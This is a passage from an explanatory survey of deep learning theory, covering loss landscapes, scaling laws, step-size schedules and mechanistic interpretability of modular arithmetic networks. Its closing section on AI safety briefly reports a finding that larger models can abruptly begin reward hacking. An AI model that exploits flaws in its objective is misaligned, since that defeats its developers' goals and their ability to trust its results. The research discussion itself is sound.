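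In 2024 Kaiyue Wen and colleagues explained this drop using a steep-sided valley like Song and colleagues', with a river along its floor. Large steps carry the parameters downstream quickly but also keep them bouncing up the valley's sides. Smaller steps let the parameters settle near the river, revealing progress that the bouncing had hidden.

A quadratic with noise reproduces the pattern:

L(x, y) = ½(100x² + 0.01y²)

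Suppose SGD's gradient noise has a standard deviation of 10 along x, the steep direction, and none along y. Training starts in the river with a loss of 1. The table gives the loss that remains along the river and the average loss from bouncing.

| Step size | River | Bouncing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 for 10,000 steps | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 0.001 for 10,000 steps | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.85 |
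| 0.01 for 10,000 steps, then 0.001 for 50 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.16 |

The last 50 steps hardly move the parameters downstream, yet they cut the total loss by about three quarters. Someone who judged the two constant step sizes by loss alone early in training would underestimate the larger one.

Wen and colleagues also suggested that the valley's shape comes from variation in how predictable the next word is in language data, because cross-entropy is more curved where the prediction is uncertain. They used the valley picture to design a learning-rate schedule and tested it on models with 100 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

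A sharp drop in loss at the end of training is not enough to establish the river picture, because noisy training on a single bowl-shaped loss surface also produces one. Even if the picture is right, it assumes that the river leads down to a low loss.

### Scaling laws

The power laws that developers extrapolate from small language models to large ones relate the loss to the number of parameters, the amount of data and the amount of computation, as Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted over 400 training runs with the formula

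L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. The constant 1.69 estimates the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.

The individual terms of the formula are less certain than their total. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed part of the data from a published plot and fitted the same kind of formula again. Their constant, which estimates the lowest attainable loss, was 1.82, which is 0.13 higher than in the first fit. Their prediction for Chinchilla's loss was about 1.97, only 0.03 higher than the first. Chinchilla's loss was therefore about 0.25 above the lowest attainable level according to the first fit, but only about 0.16 above it according to the second.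 Estimates of how close SGD comes to the best possible loss depend on this constant, which nobody can measure directly.

Scaling laws make better quantitative predictions than almost any theory of training, but they describe runs in which SGD already works. Experimenters choose a good step size and schedule before they fit the curve, and a badly tuned run ends with a higher loss than the curve predicts. The formula contains no step size, starting point or update rule, so it cannot explain why tuned runs succeed or why the others fail. Solvable models can produce similar curves, but only if theorists assume suitable feature strengths in the data.

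Simon and colleagues list scaling laws and the edge of stability as simple empirical laws, and compare them to Kepler's laws and Boyle's law. Kepler described the planets' orbits decades before Newton derived them from gravity. Theorists are closer to such a derivation for the edge of stability than for scaling laws. They can derive the value 2/η and the feedback that maintains it from the update rule, but progressive sharpening has still only been observed.

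### Convex theory and step-size schedules

In 2025 Fabian Schaipp and colleagues reported that a bound from convex optimization closely matches how a language model's loss responds to the step-size schedule. The agreement is surprising because deep networks do not have convex losses.

A simpler bound shows where such results come from. Let θ\* be a setting with the lowest loss, let R be the starting distance from it, and suppose that no gradient is longer than G. If g is the gradient at θₜ, one step changes the squared distance to θ\* as follows:

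‖θₜ₊₁ − θ\*‖² = ‖θₜ − θ\*‖² − 2ηg·(θₜ − θ\*) + η²‖g‖²

For a convex loss, g·(θₜ − θ\*) is at least L(θₜ) − L(θ\*). Adding up T steps shows that the average excess loss is at most

R²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2

The first term is large when the steps are too small for the parameters to get far enough, and the second is large when the steps are so big that they overshoot. The best step size is R/(G√T), so a run four times as long should use steps half as large.

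This derivation places no limit on curvature, so it avoids the assumption that fails at the edge of stability. But it bounds the average loss over the run, while developers care about the final loss. With a constant step size, the bound on the final loss has an extra factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Schaipp and colleagues showed that lowering the step size to zero at the end removes this factor. Their bound drops during this final phase in much the same way as the measured loss.

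They also used the bound to help choose the step size for continuing a run beyond its planned length, and to transfer the best step size from one schedule to another. Both uses noticeably lowered the loss on models with 124 million and 210 million parameters, so the bound can help set up new runs as well as match curves that experimenters had already seen.

Still, a bound is only an upper limit, and convex theory does not explain why real losses should follow its shape. The derivation uses convexity only for the inequality between each point on the path and θ\*. A non-convex loss could satisfy that inequality along a typical run, and the bound would then hold there. Someone would still have to explain why networks have this property. It implies that the negative gradient always points at least partly towards a good solution, so assuming it would assume most of what an explanation of low loss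 has to show.

### The shape of loss curves

Later work predicts whole loss curves rather than only their endpoints. In 2025 Kairong Luo and colleagues fitted a formula to the curves from a few step-size schedules and used it to predict the curves for others. They searched for the schedule with the lowest predicted final loss. The schedule they found kept the step size high for a long time before lowering it, much like the schedules developers had found by trial and error, but it gave a slightly lower loss than those did.

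The same year, Shikai Qiu and colleagues compared models of different sizes, each trained on the amount of data that makes the best use of its computation. They rescaled every loss curve so that both the computation used and the loss above a fitted floor were 1 at the end of training. The rescaled curves nearly coincided. When the step size decreased during training, the curves of different models differed less than those of one model trained with different random seeds.

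Scaling laws account for part of this agreement. In Hoffmann's formula, splitting a fixed amount of computation in the best way between parameters and tokens makes the parameter term 45% of the loss above the floor, whatever the size of the model. If the formula also held during a run, then after a fraction s of the training tokens, the loss above the floor would be

0.45 + 0.55/s^0.28

times its final value. Halfway through training, it would be about 12% above that value for a small model and a large one alike. To explain why the agreement became even closer with a decreasing step size, Qiu and colleagues added a simple model of SGD's noise.

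The agreement broke down when they scaled the step size or other settings badly, so engineers can treat a curve that departs from the common shape as an early warning of a poorly tuned run. But the explanation derives the common shape by assuming the power laws, and leaves open why the loss of a well-tuned network follows a power law.

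## Why the question differs from how networks represent information

Loss curves and sharpness measurements describe how training proceeds, but not what the network ends up computing. Many researchers therefore treat why SGD reaches a low loss as a separate question from which features and algorithms the trained network uses. Others think a good answer to either question requires part of the answer to the other.

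### Arguments for separating the questions

A trained network's outputs depend only on its weights and its input, regardless of how the weights were found. In principle, a researcher can therefore work out the network's algorithm from the weights alone, much as an engineer can work out what a chip does without knowing how the factory made it.

A network can reach a low training loss without learning features. In the lazy regime, training hardly changes the hidden activations, so it creates almost nothing new to interpret.

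A low loss also doesn't determine which algorithm a network learns. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) notes that small transformers can learn different algorithms for the same arithmetic task, including two nicknamed "clock" and "pizza". A single network can run several of them in parallel.

Finally, theories of training mostly predict aggregates such as the loss, which can stay the same when the meaning of every input changes. For example, multiplication modulo 113 gives the remainder when a product is divided by 113. Renaming the numbers from 1 to 112 turns it exactly into addition modulo 112, where numbers wrap around after 111, as hours do on a clock. The new names are exponents. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so 2 is the second power and 6 is the third. Their product is therefore the fifth power, which is 5.

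If each number has its own input unit and output unit, and the random starting weights are drawn the same way for every number, then training on products of nonzero numbers is the same as training on sums with the units renamed. Both tasks have the same distribution of loss curves, so even a perfect theory of those curves would not distinguish the tasks.

Researchers who interpret the weights do need to know what the units stand for. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a one-layer transformer that learned multiplication modulo 113. Earlier results had suggested that networks use a less interpretable method for multiplication than for addition. But the weights showed a simple pattern once the numbers were arranged by their exponents, and the network turned out to multiply by adding exponents.

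### Where understanding might lie

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that what people understand about a network is the recipe that produced it. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. They think a meaningful description has to be short, and doubt that trained weights can be described that briefly. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough to play it without losing, whereas nobody knows such a short set of rules for Go.

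How a network recognizes everyday objects may be even harder to summarize, because much of the relevant knowledge consists of arbitrary facts. Balloons, for example, are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. A network has to store such facts, so a description that left them out would not work as well as the network. The architecture, objective and learning rule, by contrast, fit on a few pages, and engineers can adapt them to new tasks.

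This argument is about which knowledge is short enough to communicate, and it does not explain why SGD works. The recipe is equally short for the parity of 3 bits out of 30 and the parity of 15, but it reaches a low population loss only on the 3-bit parity. Also, even a network full of arbitrary facts might retrieve and combine them by a short procedure. Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge that researchers may one day understand a trained image classifier.

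Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such procedures. According to Simon and colleagues, these researchers usually assume that activations encode internal variables, called features, and that successive layers combine these features in circuits. Many also assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space and matters for only a small fraction of inputs. The field still depends largely on human judgement, because meaningful functions are hard to express in mathematics. For example, nobody can write a formula that separates pictures of dogs from those of cats, so people train networks to do it.

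Simon and colleagues therefore compare interpretability to biology and their own theory of training to physics. In an interview with Imbue, a company that helped fund the work, Simon said that it is very difficult to explain cognition from quantum physics alone, but impossible to explain why neurons fire without atomic physics. He and his co-authors expect interpretability and a theory of training to help each other, since the theory could show when interpretability's assumptions hold, and interpretability gives theorists concrete phenomena to explain.

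Lillicrap and Kording had earlier warned neuroscientists against a similar analogy. A few averages describe a gas well because its atoms are interchangeable and their past soon stops affecting their behavior, whereas each brain cell may be unique and shaped by the animal's whole life. This is a good reason to doubt that a few averages could describe what a network computes, but a weaker objection to a theory that predicts the loss, which is itself an average.

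The critic who reviewed Simon and colleagues' manifesto concluded from this focus on averages that even a successful theory of training would not give anyone a rigorous way to audit a particular model.

### How a transformer adds

The best-understood example of a learned algorithm comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers between 0 and 112 modulo 113. From the trained weights, they worked out that the network places each number on a circle and adds angles. For a whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The network then does the following:

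1. It converts a and b into the sines and cosines of wa and wb.
2. It multiplies and combines these to get the cosine of the total angle, cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and gets the sine in a similar way.
3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the right answer and smaller for all others.
4. It repeats this for several frequencies and adds up the scores.

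A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. For example, 60 + 70 modulo 113 is 17. At frequency 14, each increase of 1 turns the angle by 14/113 of a circle, so an increase of 8 turns it by 112/113, almost a full circle. The wrong answer 9, which is 8 less than 17, therefore scores 0.998, barely below the right answer's 1. The network mainly used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5, the answer 9 scores 1.40 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.59.

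Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network's internal values. When they removed every wave pattern from the output scores except those at the five frequencies, the loss fell by 70%. When they removed the ten directions in the hidden activations that carry the sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than giving every answer the same probability. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 depended mostly on one frequency.

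None of this analysis required the network's training history. But once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for it earlier in training. They had trained the network on 30% of the possible pairs, with full batches and strong weight decay. To see how much the network relied on the algorithm at each stage, they removed the five frequencies from its output scores and measured how much the training loss increased.

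They found three phases in training. In the first 1,400 steps, the network memorized the training pairs, so its training loss was low but its loss on other pairs was high. Over the next 8,000 steps, the network came to rely on the trigonometric algorithm, while both losses stayed nearly flat. Between about 9,400 and 14,000 steps, weight decay removed the memorized solution, and the loss on other pairs suddenly dropped.

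An explanation of this network's low training loss could therefore cover only the first 1,400 steps, before most of the final algorithm had formed. This result strongly supports separating the questions, but it depends on the amount of data. When Nanda and colleagues gave networks enough training pairs, the training and test losses fell together. In that case, explaining why the loss fell may well require explaining how the algorithm formed.

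### Why training produces waves

The analysis of the finished transformer shows that it uses sines and cosines, but not why training arrived at them when other solutions fit the data equally well. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, attribute this result to the penalty on large weights.

A network's margin on an example is the score of the right answer minus the highest score of any wrong one. Its overall margin is the smallest of these, measured after scaling the weights to a fixed total size. An earlier theorem shows that, as the penalty on weights approaches zero, the margins of the networks with the lowest penalized loss approach the largest possible. Morwani and colleagues worked out what maximum-margin networks look like for modular addition when they have one hidden layer whose units square their inputs. If the network has at least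 4(p − 1) units, where p is the modulus, each unit in a maximum-margin network uses waves of a single frequency, and every frequency appears in at least one unit. Some solutions without this wave structure also fit every example, but they have smaller margins.

The scores from the previous example help explain why all frequencies appear. With five equally weighted frequencies, the margin is 5 − 2.59, or 2.41. If the same total weight is spread equally over all 56 frequencies, the right answer still scores 5, but the cosines for each wrong answer almost cancel, leaving about −0.04. The margin therefore rises to 5.04. Both versions have the same weight size under the theorem's measure.

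Yet Nanda's transformer used only five frequencies. Its architecture was different, and its use of ordinary weight decay may also have contributed. Weight decay penalizes squared weights, while the output of a squaring unit grows as the cube of its weights' overall size. Eight half-size units can produce as much output as one full-size unit, but they incur twice the penalty, so weight decay favours a few large units.

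The theorem also describes where training should end, without proving that gradient descent gets there or determining how long it takes. In experiments with a small penalty, trained networks did approach the predicted margin. But the theorem assumes that training uses every possible pair, so it cannot explain how a network learns the right rule from 30% of them.

Yuandong Tian studied the algebra of the exact solutions. In his account, partial solutions combine into complete ones, and training with weight decay favours the simpler combinations.

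### Following the waves through training

To explain how the waves form, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, followed similar networks from very small starting weights. At first each unit contributes almost nothing to the output, so the units hardly affect one another. Let s be the overall size of a unit's weights, and let U measure how well the unit's output, rescaled to a weight size of 1, matches the network's remaining error. Up to a constant step size, the unit grows as

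ds/dt = 3Us²

Meanwhile, the unit's weights turn in directions that increase U. Kunin and colleagues proved that U is largest when the weights form waves at the strongest frequency remaining in the error. Once enough units have grown at that frequency, they remove it from the error, and other units start to learn the next strongest. The loss plateaus while small units grow, then drops when they become large enough to affect the output.

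One test of this theory used addition modulo 20. Each number appeared as a shifted copy of the same pattern, made of three waves with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. According to the theory, learning a wave of strength A lowers the loss by A²/20, so the loss should fall from 6.56 to 1.56, then to 0.31 and finally to zero. For dormant units of a given size, halving a wave's strength should make the minimum wait eight times as long. The network learned the waves in the predicted order, and a numerical version of the theory closely matched its training path.

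For this network, the same equations explain why the loss falls and which features form, but they cover only two-layer networks with small starting weights, trained on all possible pairs. Kunin and colleagues also assumed for simplicity that a group of units starts growing together, and they have no general proof that their approximation follows gradient flow.

The theory also cannot explain why Nanda's transformer learned those five frequencies. The transformer's inputs gave each number a separate unit, which makes all frequencies equally strong in the inputs. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) derives equations for a two-layer network with inputs of this kind. In a unit that squares its input, the gradient for the output weights at each frequency is proportional to the square of the input weights' strength at that frequency.

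A small initial lead can therefore determine which frequency dominates a unit. Suppose two frequencies in one unit start with strengths of 0.011 and 0.010, have matching input and output weights, and each grow in proportion to the square of their own strength. By the time the first reaches 1, the second has reached only about 0.10. This would explain why most units end up with one frequency, and why the choice depends on the random starting weights.

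Squaring units are a simplification, since the transformer used ReLU units. But *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) reports that two-layer networks with squared activations also generalize on modular addition, so generalization there doesn't require the more complicated terms that other activation functions add. A proof for the full transformer would still have to deal with attention, weight decay and the initial memorization phase.

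### The case against a sharp separation

In 2022 Naomi Saphra compared the role of training in understanding networks to the role of evolution in understanding biology, and Simon and colleagues take up the comparison. An anatomist can describe a whale's small hip bones without knowing about evolution, but will struggle to explain why the whale has them. Nanda's transformer also had a leftover around step 9,400, when it contained both the trigonometric algorithm and the memorized solution that weight decay was about to remove. Someone who saw only those weights might look for a purpose for both.

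Knowledge of the finished network can also improve theories of training. The training loss was nearly flat while the trigonometric algorithm formed, and Nanda and colleagues could measure the algorithm's progress only because they knew which frequencies to look for. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses this case to argue that interpretability can help explain how networks learn algorithms, as well as how they run them. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) hypothesizes that only two families of circuits matter for the loss on modular addition, one that memorizes and one that generalizes. If so, a good model of the loss curve has to include both.

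Developmental interpretability mainly studies how structure forms in a network during training. Its researchers use singular learning theory to divide training into stages and look for internal changes at the transitions. For example, they estimate the learning coefficient at successive points in training. A change in this estimate can show that the geometry of the loss landscape around the weights has changed, even when the loss curve looks smooth. But the underlying theorems concern Bayesian learning, so the estimates do not by themselves explain why SGD moved from one stage to the next.

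These examples show that the two questions overlap, but they are still different questions. When a network reaches a low loss by learning features, an explanation has to include how those features grow, but not always what they mean. Kunin and colleagues can use the strengths of the waves to predict when the loss will drop, regardless of what the numbers represent.

### Representing a program and finding one

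Interpretability researchers commonly hypothesize that deep learning works because it searches for simple programs that explain the data. One defender of this idea acknowledges that it has two unsolved problems, a representation problem and a search problem.

The representation problem is to define what it means for a network's weights to contain a program. A definition based only on behaviour could not distinguish a table of all 12,769 sums modulo 113 from the trigonometric algorithm, because both give the same answers. The definition therefore has to depend on the weights, but weights vary continuously while programs are discrete. As the weights change gradually from those of one program to those of another, there may be no natural point at which the first program ends and the second begins. The defender suggests studying weights at which a network acts like a smaller one, for example because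 some of its units never activate. A network could perhaps gain or lose part of a program near such weights.

The search problem is to explain how gradient descent finds these programs in a reasonable time. Known general methods for finding the simplest program that fits some data take exponential time or longer, and gradient descent uses only local slopes. The defender expects the answer to depend mainly on how weights determine outputs. Common losses are convex in the outputs, so moving the outputs in a straight line towards the right answers never raises the loss. But it may not be possible to move the outputs that way by changing the weights.

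This happens when the two-parameter network starts training from (0.5, −0.5). Steadily raising the output from −0.25 to the target of 1 would lower the loss the whole way, but gradient descent ends at the saddle.

The defender speculates that simple programs are steps toward more complicated ones, so that gradient descent can build a program in stages. Staircase targets fit this description, but a parity of 15 bits does not, even though its program is also short. Interpreting trained networks will not by itself solve the search problem, because a network that failed to learn parity contains no parity algorithm to find.

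### What each could offer AI safety

Proponents of interpretability hope to find dangerous behaviour inside a particular model, or to predict it during training. Nanda and colleagues were concerned about abilities that appear abruptly. They cite a finding that increasing a model's parameter count by as little as 30% can lead to reward hacking, where it exploits flaws in its objective. A measurement that changes gradually beforehand, as theirs did for modular addition, might give developers a warning.

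They also say their method is far from doing this. It took a lot of manual work on one small network, and the measurements apply only to that network's task. They defined those measurements using frequencies from the trained network, so they could not have used them to predict the algorithm the network would learn in that run. Even with suitable measurements, they had no general way to predict when a sudden change would happen.

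Theorists of training hope to influence which models developers produce in the first place. In the Imbue interview, Kunin compared this to civil engineering. A bridge designer can calculate whether the bridge will stand, but someone who designs a training run chooses the data, architecture and settings without directly choosing the resulting model. A theory that connected those decisions to the model could help developers avoid risky choices. Simon and colleagues add that governments will struggle to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe, and that a theory could identify the quantities that matter. They also think people will need a theory they can understand if they are to oversee AI systems rather than leave those systems to police themselves.

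Most of these benefits have yet to be realized. The critic pointed out that simple mathematical models of how networks pack many features into few units had already led to interpretability tools that at least one leading developer uses. The critic considered this work arguably more productive than all of deep learning theory, whose main practical success, the transfer of step sizes, does not reveal what a model has learned.
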